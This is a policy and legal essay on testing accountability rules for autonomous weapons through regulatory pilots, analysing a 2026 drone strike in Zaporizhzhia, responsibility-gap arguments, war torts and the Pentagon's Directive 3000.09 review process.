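# Testing accountability rules for autonomous weapons through pilot regulations

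## What a regulatory pilot is and what accountability means

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Governments, lawyers and campaigners have proposed many rules to make people and states more accountable for what such weapons do, including duties to record attacks, investigate mistakes and put a named officer in charge. There is little evidence about which of these rules would work, and a regulatory pilot is one way to get some. In a pilot, a government applies a rule to a limited group for a fixed time, evaluates it according to a plan made before the pilot starts, and then decides whether to keep, change or drop it. Governments have run such pilots in fields as different as share trading and town planning.

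Autonomous weapons are already in use. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that they probably first killed people in 2024, when a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones hit a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. It also reports that they killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

### Which weapons count

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The definition above follows the one in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. It depends on what the human operator has to do, not on how advanced the machine is, so a weapon without modern artificial intelligence can qualify. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko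 and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition from the late 1980s that seeks out radars. The paper also reports a complaint that the US wording could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, although the directive exempts mines.

The definition excludes remotely flown drones, because an operator picks the target and decides to fire. It also excludes "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target a person has chosen. It includes weapons that an operator can watch and stop, because they will attack if the operator does nothing.

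Software that only suggests targets is more contentious. The Pentagon's Project Maven and the Israeli military's Lavender help staff find targets, but a person still decides whether to attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would regulate such software together with weapons that fire on their own, because advice can shape a lethal decision without carrying it out. That is a fair point about risk, but accountability differs between the two. Someone always chose the target of a strike that software recommended, while the only person behind an autonomous attack may be the one who switched the weapon on.

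Some weapons are autonomous in some functions or on some missions but not others. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) separates four functions of a weapon (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility) and shows that each can be autonomous without the others. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers itself but does not choose its target, whereas a Samsung sentry gun detects targets by their motion but leaves the firing to a person. A loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target to crash into, may need a person's approval on one mission and not on the next. A rule for autonomous weapons would therefore do better to classify each engagement, meaning one attack or one decision to attack, by the weapon's operating mode at the time.

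### The law that already applies

Any accountability rule would add to the laws of war, which bind attackers whatever weapon they use. The main duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians where they can, and to cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon has to make most of these judgements before activating it, about a type of target within some area and period, without knowing exactly what the weapon will strike.

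Article 36 of the same treaty requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not set a procedure for this legal review or require states to publish the result. The United States has not ratified the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

A legal review takes place before anyone uses the weapon, so it can stop an unlawful weapon from entering service but cannot establish what went wrong in a later incident or who should be held accountable.

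### What accountability means

Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. In the first sense, common in ordinary political talk, "accountable" is a compliment, close to "responsible" or "well run". In the second, accountability is an arrangement in which one party can hold another to account. Only the mechanism is definite enough for a pilot to measure.

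The standard description of accountability comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor, which may be a person or an organisation, must report and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a superior officer, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, such as a criminal sentence, a disciplinary measure, bad publicity or a forced resignation. Consequences need only be possible, so an actor whom the forum clears after a real inquiry that could have ended otherwise has still given account.

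Bovens holds that transparency alone is not accountability, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular body will examine it. heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 35 of the 80 states represented at an international summit on military AI signed recommendations that included documenting decisions so that accountability for automated weapons remains traceable. Such records serve the informing step, but they achieve little until a body with the power to ask questions reads them. Bovens also leaves formal punishment out of the definition. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone, yet they can be very effective at securing redress.

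Accountability in this sense is separate from the problem that philosophers and lawyers call a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly or lawfully be held responsible for a harm. A new reporting duty could help when no forum has questioned a plainly responsible commander, but do nothing when a forum has questioned everyone involved and concluded that nobody was at fault.

Suppose, then, that an army orders one brigade to log every engagement by its autonomous weapons, and announces a year later that accountability has improved. The announcement could mean any of the following:

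- The brigade keeps better records. More engagements have a complete log of who activated the weapon, under what orders and in what area. Nobody need have read them.
- The army opened more investigations. The logs may have exposed incidents (engagements that caused unintended harm or departed from what the commander authorised) which would once have gone unnoticed. Or the brigade may just have had a bad year.
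- Investigators found fault more often. This is the hardest change to interpret, since a rule that makes mistakes easier to prove should push the number up and a rule that makes commanders more careful should bring it down. A successful rule might do both and leave the total where it was.
- More victims received redress, such as a payment or an apology. Armies sometimes pay without admitting fault, so redress can increase while no one passes judgement on anybody.

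Complete records and finished investigations are process measures, which track whether the steps of accountability happen. Findings of fault, redress and the amount of wrongful harm are outcome measures, which track what the rule is supposed to change. Process measures are easier to collect and change sooner. Evaluators need to say before the pilot which measures will determine whether it succeeded, because if they choose from several afterwards, they will probably find one that improved.

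### What makes a rule a pilot

Lawyers usually call pilots experimental legislation. The practice goes back to seventeenth-century France but still has no generally accepted definition. *Editorial* (Ranchordás and van Klink, 2022) proposes one with the three features used here: an experimental law is temporary, applies to a limited territory or group, and is meant to be evaluated at the end. In an example from *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021), a government lets drivers on certain motorways exceed the speed limit by 20 km/h at weekends for a set period, then compares traffic flow and air quality there with roads that kept the old limit.

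The roads that kept the old limit are the comparison group, and much depends on how the government picks them. For example, in a 2004 *Final Rule*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set up a trial to find out whether the market still needed its restrictions on the prices at which traders could sell short (sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply). It put off deciding on a new permanent price restriction until it had the results. *Randomizing Law* (Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, 2011) describes how officials took the 3,000 companies of a broad share index, sorted them by exchange and then by trading volume, and exempted every third company. The old restrictions stayed in force for the rest. The trial began in May 2005 and ran for just over two years. Short selling was about 8% lower with the restrictions than without them, but the gap between buying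 and selling prices did not differ. In July 2007 the SEC abolished the restrictions for all stocks.

Abramowicz and colleagues want governments to assign legal rules at random much more often, for the same reason that drug trials assign treatments at random. If an army introduced a new rule everywhere and incidents then fell, the cause might be the rule or a lull in the fighting. Random assignment makes the groups with and without the rule alike on average, even in respects that nobody thought to measure, provided there are enough units. This condition is a serious constraint for armies, because the sample size is the number of units assigned separately. A trial across ten brigades yields ten independent observations, even if the brigades carry out thousands of engagements between them. Assigning the rule to individual operators would give a larger sample, but operators in one battalion share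 commanders and habits, so the rule would also influence those in the comparison group. *Randomizing Law* recommends using the smallest unit at which such spillover stays minimal.

People may object to legal experiments because the subjects have not consented and because equals are treated unequally. On consent, Abramowicz and colleagues argue that if a government may lawfully impose either of two rules on everybody, it may impose each of them on some people. They add that trials restricted to volunteers can test only more lenient rules, because few people volunteer for stricter ones. An army can still test a stricter duty on soldiers, because it can order units to take part. But the consent objection remains, because the people at greatest risk are civilians near the target, whom no one will ask. Abramowicz and colleagues' argument covers these civilians only if the comparison units keep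 obeying the laws of war in full, so a pilot may add to those duties but may not suspend any of them.

Courts have been fairly tolerant of pilots that treat people unequally. A US federal appeals court held in 1973 that a state need not choose between doing nothing and acting everywhere at once. In 1993, France's Constitutional Council similarly accepted such experiments, provided that the law defines their nature and scope and how officials will evaluate them.

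Legal experiments tend to go wrong in their evaluation. In 2019 the French Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, reviewed two decades of experiments. Ranchordás reports that it found contradictory objectives, badly constructed samples and measures that authorities extended to the whole country before the evaluation was finished. Some so-called experiments served only to support decisions already taken. These problems explain the insistence on planning the evaluation in advance. A defence ministry that has promised parliament a result would be tempted to do the same, and it could also classify the data.

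Three other arrangements look like pilots and lack one or more of the features.

A regulatory pilot examines a rule and the people who have to follow it, while a weapons test examines the machine. Directive 3000.09, for instance, requires testers to check that an autonomous weapon completes its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks for further instructions. Even if a weapon passed every test, a reporting rule for it could still fail because no one files the reports.

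A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator lets selected firms test products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. For example, a financial start-up might offer a new payment service to real customers for six months without meeting every licensing requirement. Ranchordás stresses that sandboxes favour a few chosen firms, whereas an experimental regulation changes the law for a representative part of the population. For autonomous weapons, an even more important difference is that a sandbox normally loosens rules, while an accountability pilot would tighten them.

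A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) note that legislatures used these clauses heavily in Covid-19 laws, where they kept restrictions from outlasting the need for them. Congress has also required the Pentagon to report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Because this requirement covers the whole department, there is no comparison group, and its expiry will not show whether the reports changed anyone's conduct.

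No government is publicly known to have run a regulatory pilot on accountability for autonomous weapons, though a ministry could run one without announcing it. The closest thing to one is a UK plan for regulatory sandboxes. In July 2026 a defence minister, Luke Pollard, told Parliament that sandbox powers in the Regulating for Growth Bill would greatly help the testing of uncrewed and autonomous systems, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing, MPs told*. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a guide for businesses, describes powers to modify or set aside legislation temporarily, and mentions trials of autonomous vessels that could lead to defence technology. The plan resembles an accountability pilot in form, with a time limit, a restricted group and an evaluation, but its purpose is different. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Review of the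 regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026) sought rules "as permissive and simple as possible", and none of its six questions to industry concerned who is accountable for the use of force.

Evidence about a pilot therefore has to come from related cases. The Zaporizhzhia strike comes first because it applies existing law to actual deaths. Three efforts inside defence ministries show how military organisations handle new duties of review, ethics or investigation: the Pentagon's approval process for autonomous weapons, trials of ethics guidelines on American and Australian projects, and the American civilian harm reforms of 2022 to 2025. The remaining four cases come from other fields and have features that the military cases lack. Sandboxes in finance and AI offer experience of running time-limited rules under a regulator's supervision. In body camera trials,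 police forces randomly assigned a record-keeping duty to armed officials. Crash reporting rules for automated vehicles require companies to disclose what their machines did. In the trial inspections that preceded the Chemical Weapons Convention, states practised intrusive checks on one another before any treaty required them to accept such checks.

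## The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front line, and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) cites Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at an American think tank, who called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. The earlier swarm attack near Bakhmut raises fewer legal questions because it reportedly killed only soldiers. The account of that attack in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) is based on claims by the drones' manufacturer.

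UN News' *Ukraine* (2026) reports that UN monitors verified at least 437 civilian deaths in Ukraine that month. The strike was small by comparison. Some of the obstacles to holding anyone accountable for it arise because no person picked the final target, but many would be the same if a person had steered the drone all the way.

### What investigators found

Nearly everything public about the drone comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, who shared their findings with The New York Times. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises those findings. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of them transmitting radio signals. The experts said they found code on that drone's computer showing which kinds of target the system could recognise and attack.

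The investigators infer from this that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. They think the onboard computer was supposed to select the exact target near the station, probably a propane tank, without anyone's approval. But they think the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded close to people sheltering there.

The deaths are the best-established part of this account, although the toll changed. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) reported that the regional governor counted two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, on the evening of the attack. The evidence that there was no radio link comes from physical inspection, but only by one side in the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones and photographed the computers inside, but Meduza points out that the newspaper's article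 does not show the remains of the drone that caused the deaths. Accounts of what the operator programmed and what the drone would have done at the end of its flight are inference.

The inference about the operator matters most legally. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators selected a category of target, not a victim. According to Meduza and The Insider, they also selected the petrol station. An operator who sends a drone to a known petrol station chooses the place and whoever is likely to be there, leaving only the final choice of object to the machine. This is a much more specific choice than releasing a drone over a whole district to look for propane tanks.

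### The operator

An operator who commits a war crime in Ukraine can face trial at the International Criminal Court (ICC), which Ukraine joined in 2025. Russia is not a member, but the court has jurisdiction over crimes on a member's territory whoever commits them. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, requires prosecutors to prove that the accused meant to engage in the conduct, unless the treaty provides otherwise. For a consequence such as a death, they must prove that the accused meant to cause it or knew that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. In 2014, in the appeal of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the court's judges described the standard as virtual certainty. An operator who launched a drone knowing only that it might hit civilians does not meet that standard.

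Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks about this strike, "Who intended those deaths?" The charge that best fits the facts does not depend on the answer, although some other charges do.

That charge is intentionally directing an attack at a civilian object. It does not require that anyone died or that the weapon hit its intended target, so the drone's failure to clear a building would be no defence. Neither would the fact that a computer was going to pick the tank. Prosecutors would have to show that the petrol station was a civilian object and that the operator knew the facts that made it one. The Lieber Institute's *Where the Environment Sits* explains that Additional Protocol I binds both Russia and Ukraine, and that it allows an attack on an object only if the object contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A station that regularly fuelled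 army trucks might meet that test.

The evidence about Russia's wider campaign makes that defence look weak. bne IntelliNews, citing CNN, reported in *Russia hits over 200 Ukrainian petrol stations in June-July campaign* (2026) that Russia had struck more than 200 stations since June, roughly three a day. ACLED, which tracks armed conflicts, judged in its *Ukraine war situation update* (2026) that a series of these attacks aimed to impede civilian access to fuel and not to achieve a military objective. A fuel market consultant told the Kyiv Independent in *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* that the campaign was also propaganda, meant to show Russians that Ukrainians were queuing for petrol too. Newsday (2026) reported that Russia has called its attacks on the power grid a legitimate part of its military campaign, and it might say the same of these strikes.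 The pattern does not prove what this operator knew about this station, but an operator taking part in such a campaign would struggle to claim an honest mistake.

A charge based on the deaths is harder to prove because prosecutors would have to show that the operator made civilians the object of the attack or, on a broader reading, knew that the attack would hit them in the ordinary course of events. ACLED noted that the attacks it examined mostly started fires without mass casualties, which the defence could use to argue that the operator expected only a fire.

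Even if the station turned out to be a military objective, prosecutors could still charge the operator with launching an attack knowing it would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. But because the drone had no radio link, the operator received no picture from it, knew only what was known before launch, and could not call off the attack when people appeared. The charge requires proof that the operator knew the harm would be excessive, so this lack of information can defeat it, even if a careful operator would have used a weapon that could be called back.

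For the charge of attacking a civilian object, the law is adequate but the evidence is missing. Neither Meduza nor The Insider names the operator or the unit. Russia controls access to the orders, to whatever intelligence the unit had about the station, and presumably to the operator. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the "War-Sustaining" Debate* warns that outsiders seldom have all the information an attacker considered, which makes it difficult to tell from public reports whether an attack was lawful.

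The law itself does not cover an operator who takes a serious risk without intending any unlawful harm. If the operator had sent the drone to an army fuel depot and it had instead attacked propane tanks at a petrol station down the road, nobody would have directed an attack at a civilian object. Awareness of the risk would not be enough under Article 30.

Other courts have set a lower standard than the ICC. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić that "wilfully" attacking civilians can include attacking them recklessly. Ukraine can also prosecute under Article 438 of its own criminal code, which covers violations of the laws of war. Prosecutors opened a case under that article after drones killed two women in Zaporizhzhia on 22 June, according to Ukrinform's *Drone attack on Zaporizhzhia kills two, wounds seven*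 (2026). Ukrainian courts can try an absent defendant, but prosecutors must still identify whom to charge.

### The commander

A commander who ordered the attack on the petrol station would be liable for giving the order, on much the same proof as the operator. Article 28 of the Rome Statute deals with commanders who gave no such order. It makes them criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if three things are true:

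- They knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing the crimes or about to commit them.
- They failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation.
- The crimes resulted from their failure to control the forces properly.

"Should have known" is a much lower bar than the one in Article 30 and seems suited to weapons that no one is watching, but it applies only if someone under the commander has committed a crime. A drone cannot commit one because it has no intentions, so the commander's liability depends on the operator's. In the fuel depot example, neither the operator nor the commander would be liable, however carelessly the unit had tested the drone.

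*Mind the Gap* (2015), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, describes further obstacles. A commander might not be able to foresee what an autonomous weapon would do, or to stop it in time, and could not punish it afterwards.

These objections are weaker in the Zaporizhzhia case. If the operator knowingly sent the drone to a civilian petrol station, there was an underlying crime. A senior commander almost certainly knew about a campaign hitting three stations a day. Commanders also had time to learn how the weapon behaved. Meduza reports that, according to Ukraine, Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, about two months before the deaths.

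The ICC has already applied this reasoning to Russian strikes on infrastructure. In June 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Sergei Shoigu, the former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, over attacks on Ukraine's power grid, partly because they had allegedly failed to control forces under their command. A conviction requires more than the reasonable grounds needed for a warrant. Prosecutors need evidence of who commanded whom, what reports the commanders received and what they could have done. In 2018 appeals judges acquitted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba of crimes by his militia abroad, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on what a distant commander could do. For the July strike, that evidence would be in Russian command records.

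### The state

Russia itself can be responsible even if no individual is proven to have committed a crime. The articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, require that the conduct be attributable to the state and breach one of its international obligations. The conduct of a state's armed forces is attributable to it even when soldiers exceed their orders. The articles contain no general requirement of intent, so what a claimant has to prove depends on the obligation. A state can breach the duty to take precautions through carelessness alone, and launching an experimental drone into a city with no means of calling it back may well be such a breach.

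State responsibility therefore covers cases that individual criminal law leaves out, including the misdirected attack on the fuel depot if Russia had not tested the drone properly. But if a state took every feasible precaution, aimed at a military objective and reasonably expected no excessive civilian harm, and the drone still malfunctioned and killed civilians, the state would have broken no rule and would owe their families nothing.

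A state that breaches the laws of war must make full reparation, but no court is available to enforce that duty in this case. The European Court of Human Rights has no jurisdiction over what Russia has done since 16 September 2022, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Since 2023 the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, has maintained a register where people can record claims for damage that Russia caused in Ukraine, but the register does not rule on the claims or pay them.

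States must also investigate war crimes that their own forces may have committed and, where appropriate, prosecute the suspects. In Bovens's terms, this duty ought to bring the actor before a forum. Russian investigators could question the operator, read the orders and examine the drone's test results, none of which Ukraine can do from wreckage. But the duty is clearest for suspected war crimes, so an army that blames an incident on a malfunction can more easily decide that it has nothing to investigate. The duty also falls on the state under suspicion. In 2019 Russia withdrew its acceptance of the standing fact-finding commission under Additional Protocol I, which could otherwise have opened an inquiry at another state's request.

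This problem predates autonomous weapons. Santos (2015), writing about the secrecy of the American drone programme, observed that accountability gaps are common in war and doubted that the world would find out about some cases in which autonomous weapons killed civilians.

### The developer

At least two kinds of developer helped to make this drone possible, and their legal positions are very different.

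The American chip company Nvidia made the computers that investigators found in the drones. It confirmed to The New York Times that the photographs showed its product, a civilian robotics module that costs a few hundred dollars. According to The Insider, the company denied selling the modules in Russia but admitted that third-party resellers offer them widely and that it cannot track each one. The ICC tries people, not companies, and its statute punishes those who assist a crime only if they do so for the purpose of facilitating it. Selling a general-purpose computer to a distributor falls far short of that standard. More evidence would probably not change that conclusion unless it showed that someone at the company knew where the modules were going and wanted them to go there.

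Whoever trained the system to recognise propane tanks is much more closely connected to the crime. Propane tanks at petrol stations are usually civilian objects, so a programmer who prepared the software to attack them might well have had the required purpose. If the army had asked for a tool to find military fuel stores, however, the same code would be very weak evidence of that purpose. The code that investigators recovered shows what the system could attack, but not what its programmers had agreed to. The relevant contracts and messages are presumably in Russia.

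Victims could try to sue a developer for compensation, which does not require proof of a crime. *Mind the Gap* considers this route impractical. The law in some countries, including the United States, shields military contractors from many such claims. Product liability generally requires a defect, and victims of war rarely have the money to sue a foreign company. Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains that the text before UN negotiators in November 2026 gives technology companies no responsibility. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that references to design, development and traceability were removed from the final version of the text after Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes.

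### The dispute over the responsibility gap

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that some weapons would leave nobody to hold responsible even if investigators had all the evidence they wanted. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An army can fight justly only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers of a truly autonomous weapon cannot fairly bear responsibility for an attack that they neither intended nor could predict, at least if they told the army about the weapon's limitations.
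3. Nor can the commander, because the order to deploy the weapon did not determine which target it would attack.
4. Nor can the weapon, because it cannot suffer, and so nobody can punish it.
5. Therefore nobody can fairly bear responsibility, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow compared the weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to kill against orders but not mature enough to take the blame.

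Few of Sparrow's critics want to put machines on trial. They disagree with him mainly about the commander. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the laws of war, replied to critics of autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He argued that people can be responsible for an engagement even if no human controlled it, because people decided how to program the weapon and to use it there. A person who programs it to commit war crimes is accountable for them, and so is a superior who knew or should have known about the programming and did nothing.

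Schmitt's argument is more convincing than Sparrow's on the known facts of Zaporizhzhia. The apparent wrong was sending a drone to a petrol station, and a person did that. Sparrow's argument was about machines far more independent than this one. A drone that fails to get around a building is much more like a stray artillery shell than a disobedient child soldier. Sparrow accepted that an officer who orders the use of long-range artillery, or other ordinary weapons that sometimes go astray, takes on responsibility for the risk.

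Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that existing law is not enough. When a drone flies without contact behind enemy lines, nobody can check afterwards what it detected or attacked, so blaming a person for the result becomes highly questionable. This is a serious problem of proof for investigators, but people on the ground still decided to launch the drone and could have recorded that decision.

Schmitt's reply is less convincing when every human decision was lawful and the outcome was terrible. In the fuel depot example, the operator chose a military target and the commander approved it. They are plainly responsible for their decision to use the drone, but whether they are to blame for the people killed down the road depends on how much they knew about the drone's failings. Most domestic legal systems handle similar cases without much trouble. When a speeding driver unintentionally kills a pedestrian,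 courts convict the driver of an offence that takes the death into account. If commanders who knowingly release an unreliable weapon are reckless in the same way, they are to blame for the deaths, and the gap lies in Article 30 of the Rome Statute. States could close it by adding an offence of recklessness to the statute. If the commander had good reason to trust the weapon, blame would be unfair, as Sparrow says, but it would be just as unfair after a well-tested missile failed.

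Sparrow's opening claim, that just fighting requires someone who can bear responsibility for each death, is also open to question. Armies have always killed people by accident, and if every such death made the fighting unjust, nearly all war would be unjust. Santos's remark about secrecy poses a different challenge, since it implies that soldiers who were plainly to blame often never have to answer to anyone. Sparrow could fairly reply that when a soldier escapes justice, the failure is one of enforcement, which a state could correct, while a killing with nobody to blame results from the choice of weapon itself. That distinction holds, but a victim's family cannot easily tell which of the two has happened.

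Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* makes a legal argument rather than a moral one like Sparrow's, and the argument depends less on how intelligent the machine is. It considers each possible defendant and concludes that existing criminal and civil law would usually hold none of them liable, although it accepts that a commander who deployed a weapon intending to commit a crime would be guilty. It recommends a ban. The Zaporizhzhia strike supports part of this argument, because five months later no court has held anyone responsible. But most of the obstacles that *Mind the Gap* attributes to autonomy have not yet come up. Prosecutors do not have a defendant, so they have not had to argue about a machine's intentions.

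### War torts

In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that criminal punishment would be wrong if an autonomous weapon did something that looked like a war crime, such as sinking a cruise ship, but no person had acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof proposes that the state that used the weapon should instead pay for serious violations of the laws of war, much as companies in many countries pay for accidents in unusually dangerous work, such as blasting, without proof that they were careless. A later article by Crootof, also called *War Torts* (2022), extends the idea to all weapons and would have states pay for lawful as well as unlawful harm to civilians.

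The later version would remove most of what the families in Zaporizhzhia now have to prove. They would need to show that a Russian weapon killed their relatives, but not who launched it, what the target was or why it exploded where it did. They would have a claim even if the attack was lawful and went wrong through no one's fault.

Human Rights Watch (2015) objects that no-fault compensation could benefit victims but would not close the accountability gap, because without a finding of fault there is less deterrence, retribution and social condemnation. It seems right about condemnation. In Bovens's terms, a state that pays automatically might never have to explain itself. The claim about deterrence is more doubtful, because a ministry that has to pay for every civilian its drones kill has a reason to buy drones that kill fewer civilians, whether or not it apologises. The strength of that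 reason would depend on the size of the payments compared with the military value of the weapon.

A more practical objection is that states would have to agree to the scheme. Russia already owes reparations for unlawful attacks and does not pay them. War torts would add a duty to pay for lawful attacks and make claims easier to prove, but victims would still need a court or fund that Russia could not ignore to collect the money. Proof could still become harder as more armies use similar drones made from the same commercial parts. Meduza reports that Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in Russian-occupied Crimea, with no known deaths so far.

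### What a rule inside one military could change

A willing army could fill many of the evidence gaps by itself. Before each launch, a unit could record who programmed the drone and who approved the attack, what place and type of object they chose, why they thought it was a military objective, and what they knew about civilians nearby. The unit would keep this record at the launch site, so it would survive even though the explosion destroys whatever the drone is carrying. The record would cover most of what prosecutors would need for a charge of attacking a civilian object, but it would not show what the drone's sensors detected in the last seconds.

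The army could also require an inquiry into every incident, including apparent malfunctions, so that commanders could not avoid one by deciding at the start that no crime had occurred. Commanders responsible for later flights would receive the results of earlier ones. After two months of such reports, a commander could no longer claim to be surprised that the drones hit buildings. These duties would also narrow some gaps in the law. Military discipline can punish negligence that the Rome Statute does not cover, and a ministry could start paying the victims it can find without requiring proof of fault. How such duties would affect an operator's or commander's legal position during a pilot is a separate question.

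A defence minister's order cannot amend Article 30, give a foreign court jurisdiction or make a chip company trace its resellers. An army can order its own investigators to examine a strike, but it cannot make an enemy believe them, and most of the witnesses and wreckage may be on the enemy's side of the front line. Above all, a rule binds only the military that adopts it. Ukraine could use one to govern its tests in Crimea, but a Russian operator would still answer only to Russian commanders. If those commanders ordered the campaign against petrol stations, better records would mainly give them a reason to keep the files secret.

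## The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons and the bills of 2026

The United States has had a rule for its own autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. The directive requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before engineers fully develop them and again before troops use them in operations. In June 2026 a Senate committee voted to turn this review into law and to require record-keeping and incident reports. If the army that launched the Zaporizhzhia drone had kept such records, investigators would at least have known which records to request.

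### Which weapons need senior review

The military service that wants a weapon must first determine whether it is autonomous. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's current policy, makes this depend on how precisely an operator selects the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous, and needs no senior review, if an operator selects an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. If the operator selects only a type of target, such as a model of tank, the weapon is autonomous. The Zaporizhzhia drone would probably count as autonomous under this test, because its operator seems to have let the computer choose which object to target at the petrol station.

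Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review:

- Weapons that defend a base, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must be able to step in, and the targets must be equipment, not people.
- Weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, under the same two conditions.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

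The Navy's Phalanx gun, which can track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, is typical of the first group. Exempting it is reasonable because a crew may have only seconds to respond and the gun mostly fires at objects with nobody inside. But defensive weapons have also killed people by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. Today the exemption would cover a Patriot battery that defended a base in automatic mode with an operator watching.

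The service must document its reasons for treating a weapon as exempt, both before development and before fielding. It can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice, but it does not have to. In practice, the service that wants the weapon makes the first judgement about whether anyone more senior will examine it. That judgement depends heavily on the Pentagon's definitions. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) wanted the Pentagon to update them but not replace them.

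### Approval, testing and waivers

An Army plan for a loitering munition that searches an area for rocket launchers and attacks any it finds shows how the review works. No exemption covers the weapon, so the Army must apply for approval before formal development. For a smaller programme, that stage begins after the preliminary design review. The plan needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer.

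The reviewers check that the design leaves commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the munition will keep to the intended time and area, and that the Army's plan for using it accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. The design must limit failures and their consequences. The Army needs plans for testing and for following the department's AI ethics principles, and its lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.

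The directive does not define "appropriate". According to a 2018 government paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the word is flexible, and the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. That flexibility is sensible as engineering, but it makes the reviewers hard to hold to account, because two sets of officials could reach opposite decisions on the same munition without either breaking the rule.

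Next, engineers verify the hardware and software, and testers then try the munition in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts to it. They look for unanticipated behaviour, check that the system withstands cyberattacks, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data. If the software changes after the first operational tests, testers must make sure that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The directive requires the department to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it leaves officials to decide the maximum failure rate.

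Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary among the reviewers, who now examine results rather than plans. Training must have shown that operators can use the munition with proper care. The controls must be easy to understand and include clear procedures for switching functions off. Lawyers must have finished their review, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the way troops use the weapon. Fielding includes sending a prototype into operational use, so the Army could not avoid this review by calling the munition experimental.

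An approval covers only what the officials reviewed. If the Army later wanted to use the munition against fuel tanks, or over cities instead of open country, the munition would probably have to go through both reviews again.

In urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review at the request of any official who takes part in it. A waiver removes the need for the two approvals, but the requirements for testing and a legal review still apply. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the review to take place later.

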